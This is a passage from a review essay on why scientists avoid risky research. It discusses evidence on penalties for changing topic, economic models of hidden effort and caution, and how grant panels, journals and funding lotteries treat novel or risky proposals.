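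Researchers who had cited the retracted paper at least twice moved 0.037 further on the pivot scale after the retraction than the comparison group did. Their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to that group. This supports the idea that changing topic lowers impact, but the effect is suspiciously large. If the move caused the whole fall, a complete pivot would lower the hit rate by about 19 percentage points, almost three times the 7 points found in an ordinary comparison of papers from 2010.

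A retraction can also undermine a scientist's unpublished results and waste months of work, whether or not they change subject, so pivoting probably doesn't explain the whole fall in hit rate. This is more obvious in a smaller test, which followed 843 authors who had repeatedly cited psychology findings that later failed to replicate. If pivoting explained the whole fall there, a complete pivot would lower the hit rate by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, but it is a good reason not to assume that pivoting is the only cause.

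COVID-19 drew researchers to a new subject. The median pivot was 0.82 for COVID-19 papers in 2020, compared with 0.60 for other papers. It was too early to count citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each paper by how often its journal had published hits in the past. They found a substantial penalty for larger pivots among COVID-19 papers too, including when they compared papers by the same person. Teams on COVID-19 papers had about 1.5 more members than was usual in their fields, and more of those members were working together for the first time. Larger teams and new collaborators were associated with higher impact, but the penalty persisted with or without them.

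The field-by-field results are weaker. Larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 89.5% of fields for other papers from 2020, but in only 59.5% of fields for COVID-19 papers. Some fields had as few as twenty COVID-19 papers, and chance alone would pull the share towards half in samples that small. Still, the penalty seems less dependable when many people are moving to the same urgent topic. For an author considering such a move, the high average citation count of COVID-19 papers could also outweigh the penalty.

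### Objections to the pivot penalty

Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, summarise an anonymous review of the working paper. The reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the method, but thought the study neglected the benefits of pivoting and that its findings might have other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also questioned measuring pivots by journal instead of by field.

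Hill and colleagues have a fairly good answer to the last objection. When they measured pivots using 154 fields instead of some 40,000 journals, the pivots looked smaller but the penalty remained.

Timing is harder to dismiss. The results for two, five and ten years show that the pivoting paper doesn't recover, but the benefit of a pivot may come from later papers. Suppose a physicist moves into neuroscience, writes two unremarkable papers while learning the subject, and then produces a series of highly cited ones. The pivot measure compares each paper only with the author's previous three years of work, so the unremarkable papers count as large pivots and the later successes as small ones. Hill and colleagues did repeat the analysis with each author's entire past work and still found a penalty. But that comparison also treats each paper separately, and a researcher deciding whether to move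 needs to know how the next ten years would go.

If journals have come to favour specialised work, the penalty for changing subject may have grown even if changing became no harder. The comparison within single journals partly addresses this concern, because high-pivot papers earn fewer citations than other papers in the same journal. It doesn't address the concern for the COVID-19 results, which show only that newcomers to the subject published in less prominent journals. We would need later citation counts to know whether their papers were also less useful.

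### When staying put carried the penalty

Bao and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern among machine learning researchers during the rise of deep learning. The data cover these researchers' papers at the ICML and NeurIPS conferences from 2003 to 2022.

They measured persistence, the reverse of a pivot, by how similar in meaning a researcher's new titles and abstracts were to their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Impact was a paper's citation rank among papers from the same conference and year, also from 0 to 100. They compared each researcher with themselves in other years, and adjusted for the researcher's previous results and for the number and standing of their co-authors.

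Before 2013, persistence made no detectable difference to citation rank. Afterwards, an extra ten points of persistence went with a rank 1.77 points lower but about 0.28 more papers a year. In years when researchers scored 70 to 80 for persistence, their papers ranked about seven points lower than in years when they scored 30 to 40, but they published 1.8 more papers. Bao and colleagues multiplied the number of papers by their average rank, and by that measure persistence was the better strategy.

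The link between output and persistence may be partly a product of the method. Two collections of five papers will often resemble each other more than two single papers do, even if the author changes topics just as much, so authors may seem more persistent in productive years than they were. Bao and colleagues compare each collection with one of equal size, but this may not remove the problem, because the collections are still larger in productive years.

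Researchers who stayed may have been penalized partly because their topics were dying. Papers ranked 0.67 points higher for each unit by which their topic's share of the conferences grew, but adjusting for this growth barely changed the penalty for persistence. When Bao and colleagues compared papers only with others on the same topic in the same year, the penalty shrank by about a fifth, which they conclude is roughly the share explained by topic popularity. The true share could be larger, because they sorted the whole field into just thirty topics, each broad enough to contain both fashionable and unfashionable methods.

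Other checks give mixed results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Add papers from ICLR, a deep learning conference founded in 2013 | Penalty falls from 1.77 to 1.54 points |
| Assume researchers who left the conferences kept their earlier citation rank | Penalty rises to 1.93 points |
| Assume researchers who left had no impact at all | No detectable penalty |
| Match 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013 | Persistent researchers rank about one point lower, which could be chance (p = 0.34) |
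| Use persistence in one year to predict impact two years later | No detectable penalty, with a third of the data |

The assumption that leavers had no impact is extreme, since other researchers went on citing their older papers. But departures are still a problem, because someone who tried deep learning and never got another paper into these conferences disappears from the data. The matched comparison suggests that the penalty is modest, but it is less precise than the main analysis and so does not contradict it. Bao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that keeping the same subject caused lower impact, and they limit their conclusions to one unusually fast change in one field.

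### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they mean different things by a move.

| | Hill and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of a move | Citing different journals | Writing about different things |
| Researchers | Authors across 154 fields | Authors at two machine learning conferences |
| Measure of success | Top 5% of field and year | Citation rank within conference and year |
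| Better-cited papers | Those close to the author's past work | After 2013, those further from it |

A specialist in kernel methods, a family of techniques that deep learning displaced, might have switched to neural networks in 2015. This would be a substantial change by the machine learning study's measure, yet the researcher might have kept reading much of the same literature and presenting to the same audience, and would have needed much of the same mathematics. Moving from crime statistics to epidemics is a bigger change. Everyone counted as a mover in the machine learning study did the new work well enough to publish at a leading conference in the field, whereas Hill and colleagues include people who moved much further and did much worse.

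The pivot measure also works poorly in computing. Citation databases often treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so a computer scientist who cites the same conference every year can seem to change subject constantly. This may be why three small computing fields show no pivot penalty, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger computing fields do show one.

Where researchers move probably matters as well. Scientists can learn from a retraction that their old subject is unsafe, but not where to go next. Machine learning researchers could move to deep learning, which was close enough for their skills to carry over. COVID-19 was an attractive subject but far from most researchers' expertise, and the penalty for moving to it was less consistent across fields. On this account, a move benefits researchers when the new subject is growing and they already know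 much of what it requires. Nobody has tested this directly, by applying both measures to the same authors and recording where each of them went.

Even if the account is right, citations would have been a poor guide for the kernel specialist. The penalty for staying with the old subject was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and was largest in 2022. A researcher who waited for citations to show that the subject was falling behind would have moved years after those who found the new results convincing.

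## Why careful researchers choose safer projects than science needs

Scientists largely decide among themselves who deserves a job, a prize or a good reputation, so if caution slows science down, they could reward bold work more and stop penalising people whose projects fail. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom use a mathematical model to explain why a sensible community would do this only to a limited extent. The community has to reward results to get researchers to work hard, but this also gives them a reason to avoid projects that might not produce any.

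### Hidden action

Economists call this a hidden-action problem. In the usual example, an employer can see what a worker produces but not how hard the worker tried. A fixed wage protects the worker from bad luck but removes the reason to work hard. Payment by results restores that reason but exposes the worker to bad luck. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the employer is the scientific community as a whole and the workers are individual researchers. Because the community consists of these researchers, it has no interests apart from theirs.

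Each researcher carries out one study, and privately chooses how risky it is and how much effort to put in.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Risk: the chance, from 0 to 1, that the study yields nothing publishable even at full effort |
| e | Effort, from 0 (none) to 1 (full) |
| v | Scientific value of the result, which is 0 if it is unpublishable |
| w(v) | Reward for a result of value v, in pay, jobs and prestige |
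| u(w) | How much the researcher values that reward |
| c(e) | What the effort costs the researcher personally |

Riskier studies fail more often, but their results are worth more when they succeed. Effort improves the chance of a valuable result. Risk costs the researcher nothing in itself, whereas effort is unpleasant, and increasingly so. The researcher's payoff is

π = average of u(w(v)) − c(e)

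where the average covers all the ways the study could turn out. Researchers are risk-averse about their livelihoods, so each further unit of reward adds less to u than the one before.

The community chooses the reward scheme, w(v). It cannot hand out more than the public provides, and the public provides more when the community produces more science. Researchers then choose the risk and effort that suit them best under that scheme.

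### An example with numbers

In the main example, a study yields a publishable result with probability √e(1 − r), and publishable results have an average value of r√e. Average output per researcher is the product of the two:

√e(1 − r) × r√e = er(1 − r)

Output is highest, at 0.25, when e = 1 and r = 0.5, and half of all studies then fail. The public gives the community resources equal to its output. Researchers value a reward of w at √w, and effort reduces their payoff by 0.1e².

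If everyone could see risk and effort, the community could require the best level of each and give every researcher a reward of 0.25, whatever they found. The payoff would be √0.25 − 0.1 = 0.4. Failure would not reduce a researcher's reward, because everyone would know it was bad luck.

If the community could observe only researchers' effort, the outcome would be almost as good. It could again reward everyone who worked hard equally, so researchers would have no reason to avoid risk. They would also have little reason to seek it, but the community could give them one by making a tiny part of their reward depend on results.

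If effort is hidden, rewarding success and failure equally stops working, because a researcher could collect the reward for doing nothing. The community can't reward only the honest failures either. A researcher who gives full effort to a study with a risk of 0.5 publishes with probability 0.5, and one who gives an effort of 0.3 to a study with a risk of only 0.1 publishes with probability 0.49. If one of them fails, the community can't tell from the failure which one it was, so any reward for bold failures would also reward low effort.

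The community has to pay more for a publication than for a failure, and this affects the choice of project. Suppose that publishing anything at all adds a fixed amount δ to u, and that each unit of scientific value adds a further b. The fixed part is worth √e(1 − r)δ on average, which is greatest for the safest study. The other part is worth er(1 − r)b, which is greatest at a risk of 0.5. The researcher's best choice lies in between:

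r = 0.5 − δ / (2b√e)

Any fixed premium for publishing thus leads researchers to choose safer studies. The community could avoid this by setting the premium, δ, to zero and rewarding only scientific value. But some publishable results are worth far more than others, so livelihoods would then vary widely, which researchers dislike.

### The scheme researchers prefer

The table compares four ways of rewarding researchers in this example. The preprint of *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* gives the outputs of 0.25 and 0.174 and the payoff of 0.40, and the other figures come from solving its equations.

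| Reward scheme | Risk | Effort | Output | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay, with risk and effort visible | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.40 |
| Hidden choices, scheme that maximises output | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.26 |
| Hidden choices, each researcher receives the value of their own result | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.222 | 0.24 |
| Hidden choices, scheme researchers prefer | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.174 | 0.33 |

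A planner who cared most about output could still get 0.25 from researchers whose choices are hidden, but a researcher with nothing to publish would then receive only 0.026, about a tenth of the average reward. The scheme that researchers prefer gives 0.070 for a failure, or 40% of the average. It makes them less bold and less hard-working, and they produce 30% less science, but their payoff rises from 0.26 to 0.33. Nobody knows in advance whose study will fail, so they all accept a lower average reward as a form of insurance.

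Gross and Bergstrom doubt that a planner could impose the more productive scheme. Judging the value of a discovery takes expert knowledge of the field, so the planner would have to ask the researchers and would end up relaying their collective judgement.

Nearly all of the fall in output from 0.25 to 0.174 comes from reduced effort. With an effort of 0.71 and the best level of risk, output would be 0.71 × 0.25, or about 0.178. Choosing safer studies lowers it to 0.174, a further loss of about 2%. The third scheme in the table leads to even safer studies but more output, because everyone works at full effort. The example shows that hidden effort can make researchers too cautious, but it is poor evidence that their caution does much harm. Different formulas would give different losses, and Gross and Bergstrom did not fit theirs to data on real scientists.

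Their proof that researchers take too little risk is also narrower than the example might suggest. It covers a simplified model, in which effort affects the chance of publishing but not the value of what gets published. In this model, the chance of publishing is e(1 − r), the average value of published results is r, and the other formulas are unchanged. Solving the equations for the researchers' preferred scheme gives a risk of about 0.37, an effort of about 0.87 and an output of 0.203. Caution lowers output by about 7% in this case.

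In the fuller model, effort and risk both make a brilliant result more likely, so a large reward for brilliance encourages both. That effect could in principle outweigh the conflict over failures. Gross and Bergstrom think this is far-fetched and have found no case of it, but they cannot rule it out.

If Gross and Bergstrom are right, a scientific community can be too cautious even though its institutions work as its members want. Some funders invite bold proposals but also ask applicants what their last grant produced. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that this apparent contradiction may be a reasonable compromise for funders who can verify only results. In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Curry asks whether the present balance might already be the most productive one that leaves researchers a tolerable working life.

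However, the scheme is reasonable only from the researchers' point of view. A patient waiting for a treatment would presumably prefer an output of 0.25, but has no say in how scientists reward each other. The public pays less when it gets less science, but it might have gladly paid for more.

### Which laboratories have successors

Researchers in the hidden-action model deliberately choose safer work. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) describes how a field could become more cautious without any of its members changing their minds. Laboratories that earn more credit place more of their students in jobs, and those students tend to work in the style they learned, so the styles of successful laboratories spread much as inherited traits do.

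O'Connor's simulation starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be conservative or risk-taking. In each round, a conservative laboratory has an 80% chance of success, which earns it one unit of credit. Risk-taking laboratories succeed less often but earn more for each success, from 2 to 20 units depending on the run. Their success rates also vary. In a typical set of runs, the best risk-taker succeeds 18% of the time, and about a third of risk-takers never succeed.

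After each round, the simulation picks a random group of laboratories, often ten, and closes the oldest one in the group. It then picks a second random group of the same size, and the laboratory in that group with the most accumulated credit founds a new one of the same kind.

Risk-taking laboratories can take over even when conservative ones earn more on average, because the risk-takers' earnings vary more. When a risky success was worth ten units, risk-takers earned an average of 0.5 units a round and conservatives 0.8, yet the two kinds took over equally often. The best risk-takers earned 1.8 units a round, more than twice what any conservative laboratory could expect. Many others earned nothing, but this hardly mattered because only the top laboratory in each group had successors. When a risky success was worth nearly 16 units, the averages were equal and the risk-takers took over every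 time.

Stronger competition in the simulation favours risk-takers further, because a solid record is even less likely to be enough when the simulation picks the most successful of fifty laboratories instead of ten. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had suggested that fierce competition for jobs makes science more conservative. Both effects could be real, since competition may frighten individual researchers into safe projects while also causing more of the new laboratories to come from the few whose gambles paid off. But O'Connor warns against reading too much into the result, because the simulation leaves out the short deadlines by which young researchers must publish to get a job.

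Conservative science has the advantage that students can usually repeat it. A student of an economist who models household bargaining can learn to build similar models, but a student of Einstein could not expect to match Einstein's discoveries. To represent this, O'Connor varied the probability that a new risk-taking laboratory inherits its parent's success rate instead of drawing a new one at random. Conservative science usually took over when inheritance was rare. When inheritance was common, risk-taking spread but also became less risky, because the lineages that spread had high success rates.

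A wide spread of rewards therefore deters risk-averse researchers from risky projects in one model, but in the other it makes risk-taking more common, through the laboratories that happen to do best. Larger rewards for risky successes could encourage risk-taking in both models, by persuading individuals and by giving successful risk-takers more successors. But if the successors cannot repeat the success, their own laboratories will soon die out. O'Connor presents the simulation as a "how-possibly" explanation, which shows that selection could make science conservative but not that it has.

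Selection can also work by removing the least successful researchers. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated research careers in *Science Utopia?* with language-model agents that chose topics, reviewed each other's submissions and left when their budgets ran out. After ten years, 41.1% of the agents that favoured topics far from their expertise were still active, compared with about 53% of those that stayed closer to it. Bad luck matters more in this kind of selection, because an agent that runs out of money cannot wait for a later success.

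The comparison with O'Connor's model is imperfect. The distant explorers were also less likely to produce a high-impact paper, so they lacked the large successes that help risk-takers in O'Connor's simulation. The agents submitted papers that real scientists had already written, so they risked rejection but not a failed experiment.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The hidden-action model depends heavily on risk aversion. If researchers in the main example valued rewards in direct proportion to their size, the community could give each a reward equal to the value of their result. They would then choose full effort and a risk of 0.5, and the conflict would disappear.

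*Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025) makes a similar point about reputation. A risky project may raise or lower a researcher's reputation, but if observers judge the outcome correctly, the average change is zero. When the safe alternative reveals nothing about ability, and successes and failures are equally likely to stay on the record, concern for reputation discourages risk only if each gain in reputation helps a career less than the one before.

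Lukyanov also argues that keeping failures on the record would make well-regarded researchers less cautious. The argument assumes that a failure which drops off the record brings no career value at all. If a hidden failure left a researcher's reputation as it was, making failures public could make these researchers more cautious.

Gross and Bergstrom assume that all researchers are alike, so the scheme that suits one suits everyone. But an able researcher who seldom fails might prefer the planner's larger rewards for success, while others would want more protection. The model does not describe how the community would settle this disagreement. Differences in ability also make failure harder to interpret because, as Curry points out, a project may fail through the researcher's incompetence as well as through boldness or idleness.

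The model probably exaggerates the problem by assuming that each researcher attempts only one study. If a researcher runs four independent studies, each with a 0.5 risk of failure, the chance that all four fail is only 1 in 16. Colleagues could also probably tell the hard-working researcher in the earlier example from the idle one after a dozen papers each. The two publish about equally often, but the hard-working researcher's papers are worth 0.5 on average and the idle one's about 0.05. The model therefore best describes someone who can finish only one or two projects before the next job application.

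Tenure, the permanent employment that US universities give after a trial period, offers a rough check on the model. Tenure makes failure less damaging but also weakens one reason to work hard, so under the model we would expect researchers to take more risks and put in less effort afterwards. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traced the work of 12,611 US faculty members over the five years before and after tenure. Their work became more novel after tenure. The number of papers held steady in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry, but declined in mathematics, economics, sociology and other fields without laboratories. Across all fields, output rose until about the tenure year and then levelled off, whether people received tenure six or fourteen years after their doctorate, so age alone does not explain the change.

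If the number of papers reflects effort, only the second group of fields fits the prediction. Tenure may do less to reduce the pressure to publish for laboratory scientists, because they rely on grants and work with students and postdocs who need papers of their own. Most faculty also spread their risks, contrary to the assumption that each researcher pursues a single study. About two-thirds took up at least one new topic after tenure, but nearly all continued with an old one.

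Hit papers, defined here as the top 5% of their year and subfield, became less common after tenure. Reduced effort or the difficulty of changing subject could explain this. Selection could too, because universities tend to give tenure to people with recent successes. Some of those people were lucky, so their hit rate would fall afterwards even if tenure didn't change their behaviour.

The model's most important assumption is that effort is hidden, because if the community could observe effort, that alone would let it remove the excess caution. Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge that supervisors and colleagues can see who works hard, but they argue that careers depend mostly on the wider field, which sees publications and not the hours or failed risky projects behind them. They make an exception for very large projects, such as those in high-energy physics, where coordinating a huge team makes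 everyone's effort visible.

Curry replies that universities could track effort through better management and reward it directly. This might help where an employer controls enough money and promotions to compete with the esteem researchers get from others in their field. But managers would have to recognise good scientific effort, which is harder than counting hours because a researcher can spend long days on a project without thinking hard about it.

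Curry also objects that the model assumes all funding is competitive, and proposes a guaranteed basic level of support. The model already allows for something similar, since the scheme researchers prefer pays them even when they have nothing to publish. In the model, raising that guaranteed pay further would weaken their incentive to work.

Curry makes a stronger objection to the assumption that unpublishable results have no scientific value. A careful negative result can save other researchers from repeating the work. It can also show that the researcher worked hard, if they can produce the methods and data. The community could then reward some failed studies without rewarding idleness, but only where reviewers can tell a sound negative result from a badly run experiment.

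## How reviewers and funders treat risky work, and what changes it

Scientists usually have to ask for more money after a risky project fails, so they have another reason for caution if funders mark down risky work. There is fairly good evidence that funders do this, although journals seem to treat novel work better.

### Renewing a grant

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, awards a standard grant called the R01. It supports a laboratory's project for a few years, after which the scientist can compete for a renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 R01 funding periods from 1980 to 2015, of which NIH renewed 45.2%.

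Azoulay and Greenblatt used four measures of risk, because no single number captures it, and calculated each from the papers a grant produced. The table compares the renewal rates of the safest and riskiest tenths of grants with the rate for those in between, in percentage points. The last column gives the drop from the safest tenth to the riskiest.

| Measure | What counts as risky | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Fall |
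|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap in citations between the grant's best and worst papers | +5.1 | −4.4 | 20.5% |
| Disruption | A paper that later work cites without also citing its sources | +8.9 | −2.2 | 24.4% |
| Pivoting | Pairs of keywords new to the scientist's own work | +4.1 | −2.8 | 15.2% |
| Standing out | Pairs of keywords absent from other grants that the same committee reviewed that year | +2.7 | −1.3 | 9.5% |

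These figures adjust for the scientist's age, citations and earlier funding, the institution's funding, the year and the review committee, among other things. Adjusting for the number and quality of the grant's papers as well narrows some of the gaps but does not remove them. It is hard to know which version is better, because good papers are a legitimate reason to renew a grant, but if risky projects yield fewer of them, adjusting for papers leaves out part of the penalty for taking risks.

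On every measure, the safest grants gained more than the riskiest ones lost. For disruption, about four-fifths of the gap comes from the advantage of work that consolidates earlier findings, and the most disruptive grants did slightly better than those just below them. NIH panels therefore seem to reward unusually safe work at least as much as they penalize unusually risky work, which gives even a scientist who takes an ordinary amount of risk a reason to take less.

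Azoulay and Greenblatt had to infer risk from results because they could not read the proposals. A wide spread of citations may come from a bold project, or from an ordinary one that included a poor paper. They describe their findings as associations, not proof that risk-taking lowers the chance of renewal, and the result on pivoting shows why. Changing direction was associated with about the same drop in the chance of renewal whether or not scientists had told NIH about the change in their original proposal. A panel had already approved the announced changes, so a later panel may simply have been disappointed with the papers, which would fit the lower citation rates that Hill and colleagues found after pivots.

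### Is the penalty too large?

A funder with limited money may be right to hold risky projects to a higher standard, but Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think that NIH goes too far. They argue that a funder should tolerate the most risk where it knows least about a project's potential value, as with newcomers and novel topics. Yet the penalty for risk was larger for new investigators than for experienced ones on most measures, and larger for novel research on two of the four, pivoting and standing out.

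They also looked at what renewed grants produced. Papers from the riskier grants generally received more citations in patents, as we would expect if risky projects had to be better to win renewal. But this compares averages, and if risky research leads to more patents in general, the riskier grants would average more patent citations even if the panel treated risky and safe projects equally. A better test would compare the risky grants that only just won renewal with the safe grants that only just did.

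The renewal data also leave out projects that nobody proposed. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) points out that researchers may change their behaviour if they believe reviewers dislike risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a private funding programme, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. People often overestimate how boldly they would act if free to, but the figure is high enough to suggest that many risky ideas never reach a review panel.

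### Judging a proposal

Reviewers can judge a grant renewal by the papers from the last grant, but for a new project they have only a proposal and a track record. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment in a real grant competition at a US medical school, which drew 150 short proposals on endocrine disease. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them.

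Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so the experiment shows clearly how an evaluator's expertise affects scores. Evaluators whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest away, probably because specialists notice more flaws. This gap was no larger for novel proposals.

Boudreau and colleagues could not assign novelty at random. They measured it by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that no published article had combined, and adjusted for the topic, the author's record and features such as length. They had the necessary information for only 689 of the 2,130 pairings of evaluator and proposal. A straight line fitted to these data puts the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel. But a little novelty raised scores, and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the fall.

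Boudreau and colleagues think that evaluators misjudge ideas beyond their experience, but they could not rule out that very novel proposals were less promising. The evaluators were estimating impact, and a project that will probably fail can have a low expected impact even if success would be very valuable.

The European Research Council (ERC) is a useful test of how funders treat risky work because the European Union founded it in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research, and it tells its panels so. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, studied applications from its first seven years. They recorded whether each applicant had recently written a highly novel paper, meaning one in the top 1% of its field and year for citing pairs of distant journals that had not been cited together before, and whether the applicant had a paper in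 the top 1% for citations.

Raw success rates showed no strong bias against novelty, but a penalty appeared when Veugelers and colleagues compared applicants with similar numbers of papers in the same field, country and year. Their estimates imply the following chances of success for an applicant who would have a 10% chance with neither kind of paper.

| Applicant's recent record | Chance of a grant |
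|---|---|
| Neither kind of paper | 10% |
| A highly novel paper only | 7% |
| Both kinds | 15% |
| A highly cited paper only | 20% |

The penalty was larger for early-career applicants. The journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), adds that it was also larger for applicants outside the top host institutions. Both versions measure the novelty of applicants' past papers, not their proposals, and a scientist with an unusual record may have applied with a routine project. The journal version sensibly calls this measure novelty, whereas the working paper treated it as a sign of risk.

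*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021) reports a similar pattern in a Swiss programme for breakthrough research. Scientists who do novel work were more likely than others to apply, but evaluators rated them lower and they were less likely to win funding. A shortage of applications from these scientists therefore cannot explain the result.

Franzoni and Stephan suggest that panels try to avoid an "empty basket", a grant that produces nothing, so they look for reasons a project might fail instead of asking what it would be worth if it worked. An experiment by Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, supports this. It used mock reviews to vary the risks and weaknesses that a proposal's main reviewers had supposedly identified. The risks predicted other reviewers' scores better than the proposal's strengths did. Reviewers' own tolerance for risk made no detectable difference, so recruiting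 bolder reviewers might not help much.

### Why journals differ from grant panels

The journals that Teplitskiy and colleagues studied accepted novel manuscripts more often than less novel ones, mostly because of editors' decisions. Overall, referees' recommendations were only weakly related to novelty. Among manuscripts with equally favourable reviews, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7.0 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. At *Cell*, the difference was 18.1 points.

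Here too, manuscripts that added a few unusual combinations of journals to a largely conventional reference list generally did best. The most conventional fifth of manuscripts had an acceptance rate 19.9 percentage points higher than the least conventional fifth. Journals may also take longer to handle novel papers, according to Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022), which summarises a study of about 700,000 publications.

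Teplitskiy and colleagues explain why grant panels differ from journals using another model by Gross and Bergstrom, in which panels judge work before it is done and journals judge it afterward. Suppose a surprising hypothesis would be worth 10 units if confirmed, and reviewers give it a 5% chance. A conventional project is worth 1 unit and has an 80% chance. Before the work begins, the surprising project has an expected value of 0.5 to the reviewers and the conventional one 0.8, so a fair-minded grant panel chooses the conventional one. The applicant may have good private reasons to put the chance at 30%, but cannot prove it. If the experiment succeeds, the applicant can show a journal the results, and the editor compares a surprising finding worth 10 units with a conventional one worth 1.

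Editors also never see most failed projects, whereas a grant panel has to consider proposals that will fail as well as ones that will succeed. And an editor who accepts a novel paper is not paying for an experiment that might produce nothing. Grant panels and editors could therefore treat novelty differently even if both judged it without prejudice.

Azoulay and Greenblatt found that novelty raised the chance of an NIH renewal by about as much as risk lowered it, whereas novelty counted against applicants to the ERC. Timing may also explain why these findings seem to conflict, since a renewal panel, like an editor, can read results. However, the studies measured novelty differently, so this is only a plausible explanation.

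Novel work can also be fairly safe. Azoulay and Greenblatt give the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed in 1984 that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The idea contradicted decades of medical opinion, but it was easy to test. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that it caused stomach inflammation.

### Funding people for longer

In an interview quoted by Franzoni and Stephan, James Rothman, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2013, described five years of failure before the first sign of success. A scientist on a three-year grant would have had to apply for renewal with nothing to show. A longer grant gives a scientist time to recover from a bad start, and one not tied to a specific project lets the scientist drop an idea that isn't working.

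The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity, funds biomedical scientists for seven years or more, encourages them to explore unfamiliar fields and makes allowance for failure, according to *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding*. In 2011, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared its investigators with similar NIH-funded scientists. According to a summary by Veugelers and colleagues, the Howard Hughes investigators used more novel keywords and produced more hits and more flops.

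If the institute had merely picked better scientists, it should have had fewer flops, not more. But it may have picked scientists who already liked to take risks, and Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso acknowledged that selection could account for the difference. In a conclusion quoted in *‘Science by consensus’ impedes scientific creativity and progress*, they also credited the institute's detailed feedback and its attention to long-term success. We therefore can't tell how much the length of the grants contributed. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* nevertheless cites the comparison in support of long, flexible awards from philanthropists.

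The ERC's grants are a less encouraging precedent. They last five years and averaged about €2 million, yet established scientists who won one became no more likely to write highly novel papers than those who were turned down. Early-career winners did become more likely to do so than applicants rejected at the final stage, but partly because the rejected applicants cut back on highly novel work, perhaps having learned that it isn't rewarded. The difference disappeared when Veugelers and colleagues used a looser definition of novelty, the top 5%. They followed applicants for only about five years, which may be too short to see the full benefit.

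Large awards to individuals leave less money for everyone else. They also tend to go to people with impressive records, who had to build those records under the ordinary rules. Secure funding also weakens the pressure to work hard, which in the hidden-action model limits how far researchers can be protected against failure.

Dividing research funding equally would avoid the problem of choosing whom to fund. *‘Science by consensus’ impedes scientific creativity and progress* cites an analysis of giving every qualified researcher the same amount. On average, researchers could keep their current PhD students and postdocs and still have money for travel and equipment, with a moderate amount left in the UK and a considerable amount in the US and the Netherlands. Very expensive projects would still need a separate competition.

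### Portfolios of grants

A scientist whose only project has a 10% chance of success will probably end up with nothing. A funder with fifty such projects has a 99.5% chance of at least one success, if the projects succeed or fail independently. A funder that judges its grants as a portfolio can therefore accept projects that would look reckless if judged individually.

Funders often set aside a small programme for risky work. In 2021 NIH made 106 such awards, worth $329 million over five years. That was equivalent to 1.4% of the number of standard grants it made that year and 1.8% of their funding. Private funders have started similar schemes, including Open Philanthropy, which also supports AI alignment research.

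Money set aside for risky research can go unspent. The US National Science Foundation once let its staff fund risky proposals without sending them to outside reviewers. Veugelers and colleagues cite an evaluation by Wagner and Alexander, which found that staff routinely used only a small part of the available money, even though a number of the projects had transformative results. Staff were evidently still cautious when they didn't need outside review.

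A panel can also change how it combines scores. Suppose three reviewers give a safe proposal 7, 7 and 7, and a bold one 10, 8 and 2. The safe proposal has the higher average, 7 to 6.7, but if the panel ignores each proposal's lowest score, the bold one wins, 9 to 7. Azoulay and Greenblatt recommend giving more weight to enthusiastic support in this way. The method helps only if reviewers disagree more about bold proposals than about safe ones. Neither Boudreau and colleagues nor Teplitskiy and colleagues found more disagreement over novel work, though the method might still help risky work that isn't especially novel.

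A bolder portfolio produces more failed grants, which a public funder has to defend to politicians. It also protects the funder but not the individual scientists. If five of the fifty projects succeed and the funder drops the other 45 scientists, each scientist still faced the same risk as before. To change their incentives, the funder must be willing to support people again after an honest failure, which brings back the hidden-action problem.

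### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers discard the weak proposals, sometimes fund a few outstanding ones directly, and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some exploratory grants this way. Supporters argue that reviewers cannot reliably rank good proposals. In Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores. If the final ranking mostly reflects noise and reviewers' dislike of risk, replacing it with a lottery loses little useful information and keeps that dislike out of the final selection.

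How much a funding lottery helps bold proposals depends on the initial screening. Suppose forty proposals deserve funding, ten of them are bold, and there is money for ten grants. A cautious panel that ranks all forty might fund one of the bold ones, whereas a lottery would fund 2.5 on average. But if the panel first discards six of the bold proposals as too weak to enter, a lottery among the remaining 34 would fund only about 1.2. There is little evidence so far on whether lotteries encourage scientists to propose bolder projects.

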